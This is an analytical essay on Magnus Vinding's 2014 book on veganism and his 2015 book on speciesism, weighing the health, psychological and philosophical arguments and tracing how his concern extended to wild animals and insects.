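# Magnus Vinding's early books on veganism and speciesism, and their place in his later work on wild animals, digital minds and future suffering

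## The 2014 book and its case for veganism

Magnus Vinding is a Danish ethics writer who writes mainly about how to reduce suffering. He co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, in 2020. His first books on animals were *Why We Should Go Vegan* (2014) and *Speciesism: Why It Is Wrong and the Implications of Rejecting It* (2015). He later wrote *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016), *You Are Them* (2017), *Effective Altruism: How Can We Best Help Others?* (2018), *Suffering-Focused Ethics: Defense and Implications* (2020), *Reasoned Politics* (2022) and *Compassionate Purpose* (2024).

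Three terms recur throughout Vinding's work. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences, in particular to suffer or to feel well. Speciesism, in a definition he takes from the philosopher Oscar Horta, is unjustified disadvantageous consideration or treatment of those not classified as belonging to a certain species. The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or a society takes into account for their own sake. Most people include dogs in their moral circle, but it is less clear whether they include chickens, since they pay for chickens to be raised and killed in ways they would not accept for a dog.

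Vinding self-published the 66-page book through CreateSpace in 2014. He argues first that people do not need animal products to be healthy, and then that humanity would be better off without them. He next discusses the animals people eat, then argues that vegetarianism is not enough because it still allows eggs and milk. An appendix answers common objections.

### Health and the excuse of necessity

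Most people accept that hurting or killing an animal requires a reason, and the best reason is need. Someone who would fall ill without meat could fairly cite their health. The book first argues against this defence. If a person can live as well on plants, the only reasons left are taste, habit, price, convenience or tradition, and the meat eater has to claim that one of these outweighs confining and killing an animal.

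The health step does not disprove that claim. A reader who thinks animals count for almost nothing could agree with the whole chapter and still eat pork. The argument therefore also needs a premise about how much animals matter, which Vinding defended at length only in the 2015 book.

Vinding relies on an old position statement of the American Dietetic Association, the professional body of dietitians in the United States, for the health claim. The association judged well-planned vegetarian and vegan diets suitable for all stages of life, including pregnancy, infancy and childhood. It has since become the Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics, and its position statements expire. According to the Plant Based News article *Academy Of Nutrition And Dietetics Updates Position On Vegan Diets*, the 2016 version expired before a new one appeared, and the gap led to speculation about the academy's stance.

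The academy's new position is narrower. In *Vegetarian Dietary Patterns for Adults*, Raj, Guest and colleagues (2025) state on its behalf that appropriately planned vegan diets can be nutritionally adequate for adults and can offer long-term health benefits. They exclude people under 18 and those who are pregnant or breastfeeding, on the ground that these stages of growth and development require specific guidance.

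This is a gap in coverage, not a finding that vegan diets harm children. Still, the academy's current position no longer supports the claim as Vinding made it, and the case for infants, children and pregnant women now has to rest on other evidence. The evidence for adults is mostly favorable. Raj and colleagues rate the evidence linking vegetarian and vegan diets to less cardiovascular disease as moderate. Most of it comes from observational studies, which cannot fully separate the effects of a diet from those of its followers' other habits. They also report, on weaker evidence, that vegans have lower bone density, more fractures, and lower levels of vitamins B12 and D.

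The argument still holds fairly well after this narrowing. It requires only that most people who buy animal products could do without them, and in rich countries most buyers are adults with access to supplements and fortified foods. If toddlers turned out to need some milk or egg, that would justify giving it to them, but not their parents eating steak. The case that animal products are necessary is stronger in poor regions where plant protein and B12 supplements are hard to get.

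### Costs to people, harm to animals

Vinding returned to the harm animal farming does to people in a 2020 essay, *Underappreciated consequentialist reasons to avoid consuming animal products*, which refers readers to the second chapter of the 2014 book for a longer review. He notes that more than 35,000 people a year die of antibiotic-resistant infections in the United States, where animals receive around 80 percent of the antibiotics used. He also cites ammonia pollution, greenhouse gases, nitrates in drinking water, and diseases that pass from animals to humans, including the 1918 flu, AIDS and COVID-19. Of these diseases, influenza is the most relevant to chicken and pig farms. AIDS and COVID-19 are weak evidence against such farms, because HIV most probably crossed to humans through the hunting and butchering of wild primates, and the origin of COVID-19 remains in dispute.

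According to the publisher's description in one listing of Vinding's book, even people who care only about themselves and other humans are obliged to go vegan, but this claim is too strong. Pandemics, resistant bacteria and pollution are good reasons to eat much less meat, regulate antibiotics and farm fewer animals, but they give no one a reason to refuse an egg from a neighbour's hens. An argument for giving up animal products entirely has to appeal to the interests of the animals.

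Few readers would dispute that farmed animals can suffer. In *Making Our Concern for Non-Human Beings Common Knowledge*, Vinding cites a 2017 US survey in which more than 80 percent of respondents agreed that farmed animals feel pain and discomfort about as much as humans do. How these animals live and die is less familiar. In the 2020 essay, Vinding says that 99 percent of farmed animals in the US, and over 90 percent globally, live on factory farms. About a million chickens and turkeys are boiled alive in US slaughterhouses each year. Fish, the great majority of farmed vertebrates, usually die by suffocation, freezing or bleeding, without being stunned first.

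The argument also applies to eggs and milk, because producing them involves confinement and killing too. Hatcheries kill most male chicks of laying breeds because the males lay no eggs and grow too slowly to sell as meat. A dairy cow has to bear calves to give milk. Farmers usually take the calves away soon after birth, and surplus calves and worn-out cows go to slaughter. A vegetarian who gives up chicken and eats more eggs may therefore do little for chickens. The case against milk is weaker if one considers only the number of animals involved, since a single cow yields a very large amount of food over her life.

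The text now on sale is a 2022 revision, in which Vinding gives the reduction of suffering as the strongest reason to go vegan. The publisher's older description of *Why We Should Go Vegan* instead emphasizes a "strong ethical obligation to go vegan" and refers to "the beings we exploit and kill". In the newer description, the aim is a transition to a system less harmful to humans and other beings alike. Booksellers print the old and new descriptions side by side, so the blurbs alone are not enough evidence that Vinding's views changed. The difference in emphasis still matters, because an obligation not to exploit animals applies equally to every animal product, whereas a case based mainly on suffering is strongest for chicken, eggs and farmed fish, where suffering is greatest, and depends on whether giving up a product actually spares any animals.

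### Whether one person's diet matters

The 2020 essay is about that last point. Consequentialists judge acts by their results, and some conclude that one person's diet changes too little to be worth the effort, especially for someone who could put that effort into charity or research. Vinding argues against this conclusion on consequentialist grounds.

He begins with the direct effect on animals, citing the essayist Brian Tomasik's estimate that a person who forgoes one chicken or fish spares roughly one from being raised and killed. Such estimates usually rest on the average effect of many purchases. Suppose a shop orders chickens in crates of 100. Nearly all purchases leave the next order unchanged, but about one in 100 makes the shop order another crate. The expected effect is 1/100 × 100, or one more chicken ordered for each one bought. The true figure is somewhat lower, because when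 some people stop buying, prices fall and others buy a little more.

Vinding argues that this also concerns people who think they buy meat from well-treated animals. He says that about 58 percent of Americans believe the animals they eat are treated well, but 99 percent of those animals are on factory farms, so many of these people must be wrong. Even people who try to avoid factory-farmed meat, he adds, often fail. He also rejects the classical utilitarian view that farming and killing an animal is acceptable if its life was good on balance, a dispute that is also part of his later work on suffering.

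Vinding thinks the direct effect may not be the most important one. Money spent on animal products goes to an industry that lobbies and advertises against moral concern for animals, and he calls this a sort of "anti-charity". If it hardens people's attitudes to animals in general, it could affect many more animals than the ones people eat, including wild animals. The mechanism is plausible, but he gives no estimate of its size, and one household's share of an industry's lobbying budget must be tiny, so this effect is hard to weigh against the others.

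Vinding next argues that eating meat in public signals to others that animals are legitimately food, whatever the eater privately thinks of factory farms, while declining it works as a small piece of activism. He compares eating meat in public to making racist remarks out of earshot of their targets, which most people consider harmful because of its effect on attitudes over time. The comparison is strained, because eating meat, unlike making a remark, does not usually state an opinion. His own evidence also complicates the argument. To show that fear of stigma biases people against giving up meat, he cites a US study in which only drug addicts were evaluated more negatively than vegetarians and vegans. If people dislike vegans that much, some of the signals vegans send will put others off.

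Diet is not central to his strategy, however. In the same essay he says that most animal advocates focus far too much on individual consumers compared with institutions and wild animals, and by 2016 he had argued that opposition to speciesism is a better message than veganism.

### Eating meat and seeing minds

Vinding suggests that the most important reason to be vegan, for a consequentialist deciding where to put time and money, may be that eating animals affects the eater's own judgment. People who eat animals have a motive to believe that animals feel little, and that belief could distort their priorities. He cites three sets of experiments.

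In the earliest study, *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status* (2010), Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian gave participants dried beef or dried nuts to eat and then asked them about a cow. Those who had eaten beef felt less obliged to show moral concern for animals in general and gave the cow a lower moral status. Eating beef only indirectly affected the mental states participants attributed to the cow.

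Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011), in *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing*, had people read about an animal in a distant country, varying whether the text presented it as food, whether it was killed, and whether humans were responsible for its death. Presenting the animal as food was enough to lower participants' estimate of its capacity to suffer, and with it their moral concern. Whether it was killed and whether humans were responsible had no such effect.

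In *Don't Mind Meat?* (2011), Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues ran three studies with Australian students. In the first, 63 meat eaters rated 32 animals on ten mental capacities, such as pain, fear and planning, and said whether they would eat them. They saw less mind in the animals they considered more edible. In the second, 66 meat eaters rated a cow and a sheep after reading that one was grazing in a paddock and the other was bound for the abattoir. They attributed slightly less mind to the animal bound for the abattoir.

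In the third study, 120 students rated a cow or a sheep, then wrote an essay on how meat gets to the supermarket, with apples and roast meat in front of them. Half expected to taste the meat afterwards, and the other half expected to taste an apple. Before tasting anything, they rated the other animal. Ratings dropped only in the group that expected meat. Those who lowered their ratings more also reported fewer unpleasant feelings, which fits the researchers' explanation that denying minds relieves the discomfort of liking both animals and meat.

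*Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the first two studies with 959 American meat eaters, using methods registered in advance, and replicated both results. In the table, correlations range from −1 to 1, and effect sizes are in standard deviations.

| Result | Bastian and colleagues | Jacobs and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of an animal's perceived mind with its edibility | −0.42 | −0.45 |
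| Correlation of perceived mind with the wrongness of eating the animal | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Lower mind ratings for an animal bound for slaughter (effect size) | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Change in mind ratings when expecting to eat meat (seven-point scale) | 4.31 to 4.03 | not retested |

The replication succeeded, but the evidence still has limits. The slaughter effect is small, at 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. Perceived mind correlates with edibility across animals, but barely across people. Jacobs and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.06 between how much mind a person saw in animals overall and how willing that person was to eat them. Both teams also showed the grazing animal first and the one bound for slaughter second, so some of the drop in perceived mind could come from the order. In the original paper, however, a separate group of 57 vegetarians showed no drop, and neither did the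 students who expected to eat an apple, which counts against an order effect.

The explanation has less support than the effect. If people deny animals' minds to escape a conflict between caring about animals and eating them, those who care most should show the strongest denial. In *Meating of the Minds*, Tan, Bastian and Smillie (2024) found stronger denial among people committed to eating meat, those less able to regulate their emotions, and those low in the personality trait of openness and intellect. In the first of their two studies, however, a feeling of solidarity with animals did not predict stronger denial. *The 'me' in meat* describes a more direct test, in which researchers had participants affirm their own worth. The theory was that people secure in their self-image have less need to explain the conflict away. The researchers found no evidence that the exercise changed beliefs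 about animal minds.

The experiments most relevant to Vinding's argument are those in which people ate meat or expected to, and Jacobs and colleagues did not try to replicate these. Even taken at face value, they show only a small shift within a single session, whereas Vinding worries about how a lifetime of meals affects people's considered views. The closest evidence comes from *Diet Predicts Mind and Moral Concern*, in which Hankins, Jenkins and colleagues found that vegetarians and vegans see more mind than omnivores do in most categories of animal, including many that nobody farms. Diet may have shaped those perceptions, or people who already saw more mind in animals may have stopped eating meat. Vegans also have a motive to rate animal minds highly, since a high rating vindicates what they have given up. Vinding's advice to distrust conclusions that happen to suit us is easier to defend,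 and it applies to vegans as well as meat-eaters.

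## The 2015 book and its argument against speciesism

The case for veganism depends on how much animals matter. Vinding took up that question the following year in *Speciesism*, a 90-page paperback published through CreateSpace in May 2015. In Part I he argues that discrimination based on species is unjustifiable, and in Part II he works out what people would have to change if they agreed. A later revised edition softens the wording.

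### What the word covers

Richard Ryder, a clinical psychologist in Oxford, coined "speciesism" in 1970. The philosopher Peter Singer, then a graduate student there, popularised the word in *Animal Liberation* (1975). According to Hopster's *Science and Speciesism* (2022), Singer defined it as a bias in favour of members of one's own species and against members of others.

Vinding instead uses Horta's broader definition from *What Is Speciesism?* (2010). It covers unjustified preferences among animals too, so a person who loves dogs and gives no thought to pigs may be a speciesist. It also applies whatever reason the person gives. Horta rejects limiting the term to people who cite only species membership, because nobody limits "racism" that way. A Ku Klux Klan member who looks down on other groups for their supposedly less developed culture is still a racist.

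Under this definition, speciesism is always unjustified, so the claim in Vinding's subtitle that it is wrong is automatically true. Horta accepts that giving human interests more weight would not be speciesist if there were a sound justification for it. Vinding therefore has to defend the substantive claim that people's ordinary lower regard for animals has no such justification. Some philosophers prefer a neutral definition, on which speciesism could in principle be right, but they would still have to settle whether this lower regard is justified.

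### The argument in Part I

Vinding's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Among humans, we hold that sentience alone is enough for moral standing. Someone who can suffer counts, however little they can reason or contribute.
2. Species is no more relevant to moral standing than skin colour or sex.
3. Giving a sentient being less concern because of its species is therefore unjustified.

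Most of the disagreement is about the comparison with skin colour and sex. When Ryder first made the comparison, he said that race and species are both vague terms for sorting creatures largely by physical appearance. That is a poor basis for it, because a human and a hen differ in much more than appearance. The American philosopher Carl Cohen made this objection in 1986, arguing that species, unlike races, differ in morally relevant ways. Hopster answers that Cohen misread Singer, who asks for equal concern only where interests are alike and leaves open how often they are.

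The comparison can still hold despite Cohen's point if it is about membership alone. Humans usually have capacities that hens lack, and those capacities may matter. Vinding claims that after accounting for them, species membership itself makes no further moral difference.

### Equal consideration and different treatment

Opposing speciesism means giving similar interests similar weight, which often calls for different treatment. Vinding uses the examples of voting and medical screening to answer the common misunderstanding that opponents of speciesism want animals treated exactly like people. A dog loses nothing by lacking a vote it could never use, and a man is not wronged when his doctor does not screen him for cervical cancer.

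The philosopher Mary Midgley argued that species differs from race because nobody can look after an animal properly without knowing what species it is. Animals differ in the temperature, water, space and company they need. Horta replies with the example of two equally ill patients, one with liver disease and one with heart disease. A doctor who cares equally about both will treat them differently, and has to know which disease each one has. We can therefore use Midgley's facts to work out how to meet an animal's interests, but not how much those interests count.

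Sophie Grace Chappell, a philosopher who defends animal rights, uses much the same medical examples against anti-speciesism. Chappell argues in *What animal rights advocates get wrong* that it is either trivial or false to say that discrimination by species is wrong. If "discriminate" means treating someone differently in a morally wrong way, the claim is true by definition. If it just means treating beings differently, the claim is false, since vets rightly treat cats and horses differently, and doctors offer mammograms to women and prostate checks to men.

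She can fairly call the slogan "speciesism is wrong" trivial, given how Horta defines speciesism. But Vinding's principle has a third reading, that it is wrong to give an interest less weight because of the species of the individual who has it. Mammograms are not a counterexample to this reading, and it is far from trivial, since most people who buy bacon would have to reject it or change what they buy.

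Chappell also holds that animals can be defended without any principle about discrimination, through an ethics of love and attention that recognises their inherent value. This is a real alternative, and probably closer to how many people came to care about animals, but it is less certain to extend to animals that people find hard to love. Vinding observes in a later essay, *Notes on the Utility of Anti-Speciesist Advocacy*, that an ant-sized chimpanzee would get less compassion from us than a normal one. A principle of equal consideration is meant to correct for that, whereas an ethics of attention depends on people learning to look more carefully.

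### The appeal to intelligence

Vinding responds to the view, held by many people, that humans count for more because they are more intelligent, or because they can speak, reason or make moral judgments. He argues that for any such trait, some humans lack it, yet almost nobody concludes that their pain matters less. Newborn babies cannot reason or talk, some people with severe intellectual disabilities never will, and people with advanced dementia no longer can.

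Philosophers call this the argument from marginal cases or, as Horta prefers, the argument from species overlap. Hopster sets it out in two steps. First, any property that only humans have is missing in some humans. Babies, for example, lack moral judgment. Second, any property that all humans have, such as the ability to feel pain, is also found in many other animals, including pigs.

Someone who wants to keep intelligence as the test can give up full concern for the humans who fail it, which few people will do, or extend full concern to animals with similar capacities, as Vinding wants. They can also look beyond present capacities for something that sets humans apart. Past or future ability to reason might cover a person with dementia, who once could reason, and a baby, who probably will, but it doesn't cover a person who has been profoundly disabled from birth.

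The argument also leaves considerable room for human intelligence to matter. Jeff McMahan, another philosopher Hopster discusses, argues that suffering usually does more damage in a human life because it disrupts accomplishments and relationships that animals do not have. Vinding could accept this, since the claim concerns what suffering does to a particular individual, and the same reasoning would apply to a human whose life lacked those accomplishments and relationships.

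### Beings that could have been persons

The American philosopher Shelly Kagan has proposed a feature meant to cover the humans on whom the overlap argument relies. Under his view, modal personism, it matters whether a being could have been a person, roughly a self-aware being with plans and a sense of its own future. A woman who suffered brain damage at birth never became a person in this sense but could have, whereas a pig could not. As Hopster presents the view, all humans and no other animals have this potential.

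Kagan's proposal fits some of people's intuitions. We consider the woman's condition a misfortune, while nobody thinks a pig is unfortunate because it can't read. If a drug could restore lost abilities, we might have a special reason to give it to her. It is much harder to see why the life she might have had should make her toothache count for more than a pig's equally painful one.

The proposal also has trouble with humans whose genes ruled out personhood from conception. Either they lack the higher status, or "could have been a person" has to include having had quite different genes. A defender of the second option must then explain why the same allowance does not extend to the pig. If the answer is that the pig belongs to the wrong species, the defender is again relying on species membership itself.

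Singer replied in 2016 that Kagan had misread the principle of equal consideration, and he did not accept that a being's interests gain weight because it could have been a person. In a 2009 passage quoted by Hopster, Singer holds that pain is equally bad whoever feels it, while how great a loss death is depends partly on how aware the being was of existing over time. His view therefore accommodates part of what makes a ranking attractive, since someone can save a child before a pig without discounting the pig's pain.

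In *How to Count Animals* (2019), Kagan also argues that animals have a lower status than humans because equal status would demand too much of humans. Many theories of justice give priority to those who are worst off. If animals had equal status, they would be the worst off, and humans would have to devote nearly all their resources to them, which Kagan finds unacceptable. But people would be reluctant to give up so much whether or not justice required it, so their reluctance is weak evidence against equal status. The theory of justice could also be wrong.

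Much of the case against factory farming would hold even if animal suffering counted for far less than human suffering. If a chicken's pain counted for a tenth as much as a human's, six weeks of misery in a broiler shed would still matter as much as about four days of comparable misery for a person. In return, people get a few meals that could have been made from something else.

### Loyalty to humans

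The British philosopher Bernard Williams accepted the accusation of bias but denied that it was damaging. In his essay *The Human Prejudice*, he argued that ethics is unavoidably a human project that relies on human concepts. He thought that we cannot help treating the fact that someone is human as a moral reason, and that this prejudice is defensible.

The first part of Williams's argument gives him little support. People can only think with human concepts, but they can use those concepts to think about what happens to a pig, including that it is in pain. His appeal to loyalty is stronger. Most of us think parents may favour their own children without having to prove that those children are more sentient or more intelligent than others. Perhaps humans may favour humans in the same way.

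Singer replies, as Hopster reports, that racists and sexists could defend themselves in the same way. A defender of Williams might say that appeals to race have usually come with false beliefs about other races, and that loyalty to fellow humans needs no such beliefs. That is a fair distinction, but it does not cover a racist who has no false beliefs about other races and simply prefers people who look like him. It is also unclear where the loyalty should stop. Horta points out that "human" strictly refers to the whole genus *Homo*, which once included *Homo erectus* and *Homo habilis*, and suspects that many people would discriminate against these species if they were still alive.

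Loyalty is a better reason for helping one's own than for harming outsiders. A father may buy his daughter a bicycle without buying one for the child next door, but he may not steal the neighbour's bicycle for her. Williams's view could justify spending more on human hospitals than on animal shelters. It could justify confining and killing billions of animals for food only if loyalty also permitted serious harm to outsiders for modest benefits, which is a much stronger claim.

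Kagan and Williams both draw on a widely shared sense that humans matter more, and another reply is to question where that sense comes from. Hopster describes an argument by the philosopher François Jaquet that speciesist attitudes result from the discomfort of caring about animals while eating them, and that this origin makes those attitudes less trustworthy. The argument is weak because the evidence that discomfort explains the denial of animal minds is mixed, and many lifelong vegetarians would also rescue a human first.

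### Whether sentience is enough

The overlap argument compares individuals. If a newborn has full moral standing, and a pig has every capacity the newborn has, then the pig has full standing too, unless species itself makes the difference. This strongly supports the claim that species alone does not matter. It does not yet show that sentience alone is enough, because newborns and people with profound disabilities usually have other capacities, such as wanting things and becoming attached to the people around them.

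A critic could therefore reject speciesism and still require more than sentience for moral standing. Tom Regan, a founder of modern animal ethics, held roughly this view. He used the term speciesism, but argued that animals have rights because they are "subjects of a life", beings with desires, memories and a welfare of their own. By contrast, Hopster cites the activist Joan Dunayer, who wants basic rights for every sentient creature and calls Singer and Regan "new speciesists" because they give extra weight to humans and to animals that resemble them.

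To conclude that sentience alone is enough for moral standing, Vinding needs a strong premise about humans, namely that someone who had lost everything except the capacity to suffer would still have standing. This is plausible when the question is whether we may make them suffer. Nobody thinks it would be acceptable to burn a patient who no longer recognises anyone and remembers nothing but still feels pain, and the reason seems to be just that it would hurt. It is less clear that sentience alone determines how bad it is to kill someone painlessly, or whether they may be owned. Many people would also want to protect that patient from being killed, but they might cite her earlier wishes or her family, and neither reason applies to a hen.

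Having moral standing is also different from having equal priority. Vinding says in the *Notes* that anti-speciesism does not imply that a mosquito has the same moral value as an elephant, just as opposing discrimination among humans does not imply that a fetus has the same value as an adult. An individual's traits still matter, because they affect which interests it has and how strong those interests are. The principle is to "prioritize equal interests equally", but applying it requires comparing interests across very different animals, which is hard.

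### What Part II asks people to change

Part II applies the argument to human use of animals, to nature and to insects. On human use, Vinding argues for veganism and for ending animals' status as property, opposes vivisection (experiments on living animals), recommends changes in language, and answers the charge that these views are anti-human.

His later *Notes* offer a test that connects these positions: "what would we do if they were human?" Vinding thinks people learned to reject racism more from history and arguments about consistency than from calculating consequences. The test lets them apply those lessons to animals without having to work them out again. He says it gives a clear case for veganism and against "happy meat" (meat from animals that lived well).

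The result of the test depends on which human one imagines. If it is an ordinary adult, the test implies that cows should be allowed to vote. In his 2020 essay on eating animals, Vinding uses a better comparison, a group of humans with the mental abilities of pigs. Few people would accept farming and eating such humans, however pleasant their lives had been. This version of the test goes further than equal concern for suffering, because it also rules out painless killing. Singer could accept everything Vinding says about pain and still hesitate to reject such killing, because he thinks death can be a smaller loss for a being with little sense of its own future.

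Property raises a similar issue. Animal welfare laws restrict what owners may do, but an owner can still buy, sell and usually kill an animal. Vinding asks how one would make a solid consequentialist case against human slavery, which he says is not easy, and whether that case would apply equally to animals as property. The comparison is strongest for farmed animals, whose owners profit from killing them. A well-kept dog is a harder case, though dogs could stop being property and still have people who make decisions for them, as children do. Hopster describes a proposal by the political theorists Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka to make domesticated animals co-citizens, with a right not to be killed and a claim on the state for some of what they need to flourish.

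Vivisection is a harder test of the argument than diet, because an experiment might help to cure a disease, whereas a pork chop gives someone a pleasant dinner. In *Vivisection, Part Two*, on his website the Abolitionist Approach, the law professor Gary Francione argues that even real necessity would not justify experiments on animals. We forbid experiments on unwilling humans, even though they would produce better data because researchers would not have to extrapolate from another species.

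That reply works well against people who think humans have an absolute right not to be experimented on but animals have no such right. It works less well against a consistent consequentialist, who might allow a rare and very valuable experiment on an animal or on a human with similar capacities. Rejecting speciesism rules out the double standard, but justifying a complete ban on vivisection requires a further premise about rights or about the experiments' consequences. Most people seem to apply the double standard. According to research summarised by Hopster, people are more reluctant to harm a few humans to save more humans than to harm a few animals to save more animals.

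Vinding uses this changed language in his own later writing. He refers to "non-human individuals", puts "farm animals" and "animal products" in quotation marks, and writes of an animal's flesh as "her flesh". Faunalytics' *How Do People Feel About Non-Speciesist Language?* describes an experiment in which 250 British adults read messages that either called a pig "it" and the meat "pork" or called the pig "she" and the meat "flesh". Bratanova and colleagues' experiment on presenting animals as food gives some reason to think words matter, but it varied the description of a whole animal, and changing a single pronoun may have much less effect. Unfamiliar wording could also irritate the meat eaters it is meant to persuade.

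The premises of Part I are enough to rebut the charge of being anti-human, if that means hostility to people. Humans are sentient, so their interests count as fully as before, and those who would be excluded if moral consideration depended on intelligence are better protected when it doesn't. Concern for animals also does not seem to come at the expense of concern for people. Hopster cites findings that speciesist attitudes tend to accompany racism, sexism and homophobia, although this correlation cannot show that reducing one would reduce the others.

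The charge is harder to dismiss if it means that humans would lose something. They would no longer always come first when their interests conflicted with those of animals, and animals would also have a claim to money and medical research that now serve only people. Kagan worries about this loss, which grows with the number of animals that count morally.

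## From farmed animals to wild animals and insects, 2015 to 2022

In three further chapters of *Speciesism*, Vinding turns from animals that people eat, experiment on or own to animals that people mostly leave alone. He argues against conservationism and for intervention in nature, and adds a short note on insects. In later essays, he describes wild-animal suffering as by far the largest source of suffering today.

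### From not harming to helping

Vinding moves from avoiding harm to giving help by appealing to what people already believe about humans. Most of us think we should help the victims of a famine or an epidemic even if we did nothing to cause it. If species makes no difference to how much an interest counts, we should also help an animal that is starving or sick in the wild. *Refusing Help and Inflicting Harm* (2015) reaches the same conclusion and extends it to altering ecosystems.

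The Cambridge Blog states that this argument depends on our having reasons to help others in need at all. Someone who thinks we owe strangers only to leave them in peace can therefore reject the conclusion without being a speciesist. Few people hold that view. Many more think we owe distant strangers only limited help, and equal treatment would then give wild animals an equally limited claim.

Most of the help Vinding mentions is familiar, such as vaccinating animals and curing their diseases. Predation is a harder case. In *The morality of animals*, Belshaw imagines a walker who finds a stoat about to kill a rabbit and could scare both away by clapping. The comparison with famine relief gives little guidance here, because saving the rabbit deprives the stoat of a meal.

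Conservationists usually want to protect species and ecosystems, and some support killing large numbers of animals to do so. Vinding considers this speciesist, because nobody would accept killing large numbers of humans to protect biodiversity. *Why we should give moral consideration to individuals rather than species*, by Animal Ethics, argues that a species has no well-being of its own, so it is wrong to preserve one at the expense of sentient individuals of another.

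The environmental writer George Monbiot heard a similar argument after he killed a deer. In *In Defence of Speciesism*, Monbiot (2020) quotes a protester who asked why humans may not be shot for their environmental impact if deer may be, since the human impact is far worse. Monbiot openly defends speciesism, but he also warns of slow and agonising deaths if nobody acts. That warning is a more serious problem for Vinding, who wants to prevent such deaths. Vinding's own test is to ask what we would do for humans. If a human population were outgrowing its food supply, we would offer food and contraception rather than suggest a cull. Wildlife managers already give contraceptives to some herds of deer and wild horses, although culling is usually cheaper.

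### Preventing births in nature

In *The Speciesism of Leaving Nature Alone*, Vinding (2016) asks whether most wild animals should be born at all. Anti-natalism is the view that it is wrong to bring new beings into existence, and in the second half of the essay's title Vinding describes his argument as a "theoretical case" for applying it to wildlife. He later summarised his claim as being that if we judge births in nature by the standards we apply to human births, we should in theory prevent the vast majority of them, provided we can keep everything else equal.

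The reason is that many wild species have hundreds or thousands of young and leave them to fend for themselves, so the vast majority die within days (Sebo 2021, *Wild Animal Ethics*). If a pair of fish produces 10,000 young over a lifetime and the population is stable, on average two of them survive to replace their parents. If a human couple knew that 9,998 of their 10,000 children would soon starve or be eaten by predators, almost everyone would advise them not to have any.

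The claim concerns preventing births, so it does not imply killing animals that already exist. It is also not a plan to sterilise a forest, where everything else would not stay equal because fewer animals of one species could mean more of another. Raal (2022), in *Better never to have been in the wild*, defends only a "weak" wildlife antinatalism. A practical reason for such restraint is that people and other animals depend on pollinators and other wild species.

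Vinding does not extend the conclusion to humans. In *Anti-natalism and the future of suffering* (2015), he had already argued that humanity must engage with the world to minimise suffering, not opt out of it. In *Antinatalism and reducing suffering* (2021), he adds that preventing a human birth might increase suffering, because fewer people could leave more habitat and therefore more wild animals. He advises anti-natalists to concentrate on wildlife, where he thinks the case is easier and more important to make.

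The comparison with human parents is less persuasive for animals that have few young. For most of history, about half of all children died before adulthood, yet few people conclude that their parents should not have had children. The lives of those who survived seem to matter. Vinding's conclusion is therefore much easier to accept for cod and frogs than for elephants or albatrosses.

### The argument from numbers

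Vinding's case for giving wild animals more attention depends on how many there are. Counting only vertebrates, he says, they outnumber farmed animals by at least 1,000 to one, and perhaps by more than 100,000 to one. To people who doubt that life in nature is generally bad, he replies that even if only one wild animal in ten lived as badly as the average animal on a factory farm, there would still be 100 such wild animals for every farmed animal, at the lower ratio.

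Most of this ratio comes from fish. Brian Tomasik has conservatively estimated that there are at least 60 billion wild land birds and 100 billion wild land mammals, about seven times the roughly 24 billion livestock. If one in ten of those birds and mammals lived as badly as a factory-farmed animal, that would be about 16 billion animals on these estimates, fewer than the livestock. Tomasik's estimate for wild fish is at least 10 trillion, and Vinding later used a figure of one quadrillion. Anyone unsure that small fish can suffer, or who thinks they suffer much less than hens do, should therefore discount the argument considerably.

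The one-in-ten figure is an assumption too. Early death is common in nature, but a fish larva that dies on its third day has little time to suffer, while a caged hen may suffer for more than a year.

Vinding also replies that the duty to help does not depend on whether wild lives are bad overall. We help people after an earthquake without first deciding that their lives are not worth living. This is a good reply for vaccination or rescue, but it does not cover preventing births, which makes sense only if most of those lives would have been bad. Sebo considers it far from clear that wild animals have lives worth living on average. Horta (2018) goes further in *Concern for Wild Animal Suffering and Environmental Ethics*, concluding that suffering and early death outweigh well-being in nature.

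### Insects and neuron counts

Vinding estimates that wild invertebrates outnumber wild vertebrates by at least ten thousand to one, yet animal advocates have mostly ignored them. In *The catastrophic rise of insect farming*, he suspects this is partly because insects do not appeal to our emotions.

*Reasons to include insects in animal advocacy* (Vinding, 2022) compares five groups of animals, using rough figures for how many are alive at any time and how many neurons each animal has.

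| Animals | Number alive | Neurons in each | Total neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmed pigs | 780 million | 2.2 billion | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Farmed chickens | 33 billion | 200 million | 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Fish, mostly wild | 10¹⁵ | 1 million | 10²¹ |
| Land arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) | 10¹⁹ | 15,000 | 1.5 × 10²³ |
| Nematodes (roundworms) | 10²¹ | 300 | 3 × 10²³ |

At each step, each animal has fewer neurons, but the number of animals rises enough that the total number of neurons increases. A land arthropod has about 67 times fewer neurons than a fish, but there are 10,000 times as many land arthropods, so their total is 150 times larger. Eight billion humans with 86 billion neurons each have about 7 × 10²⁰ in all, roughly 1/200 of the arthropod total.

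Advocates who put chickens and fish ahead of pigs usually do so because there are so many of them, and Vinding sees no obvious reason why this argument should stop at fish. He says he is making no claim about the moral relevance of neurons.

One possible reason is that insects may not be able to suffer. Vinding agrees that our confidence that an animal can suffer should fall somewhat at each step from humans to pigs, chickens, fish and insects, but he doubts that it should fall much more sharply between fish and insects than at the earlier steps. By his figures, the last common ancestor of humans and pigs lived 100 to 125 million years ago, that of humans and chickens about 300 million, that of humans and fish 400 to 485 million, and that of humans and insects about 575 million, so the evolutionary distance grows fairly evenly.

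Vinding considers ancestry weak evidence of whether an animal feels pain, since starfish are more closely related to us than octopuses are, yet octopuses are much more likely to feel pain. He gives more weight to the growing behavioural and neurological evidence of pain in insects. He accepts that there is less reason for confidence about nematodes than about insects, partly because nematodes lack sodium channels that appear to be critical to pain signals in other animals.

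The sequence need not continue to bacteria or atoms, because the probability of suffering matters as well as the numbers. If one group is 100 times as numerous as another but 10,000 times less likely to be able to suffer, its expected number of sufferers is 100 times smaller. Insects are so numerous that even a tiny probability can give them the larger expected number. There are about 300 million land arthropods for every farmed chicken, so a one-in-a-million chance that they can suffer would still leave an expected 300 sufferers per chicken. Many people would distrust a method that gives such weight to a remote possibility.

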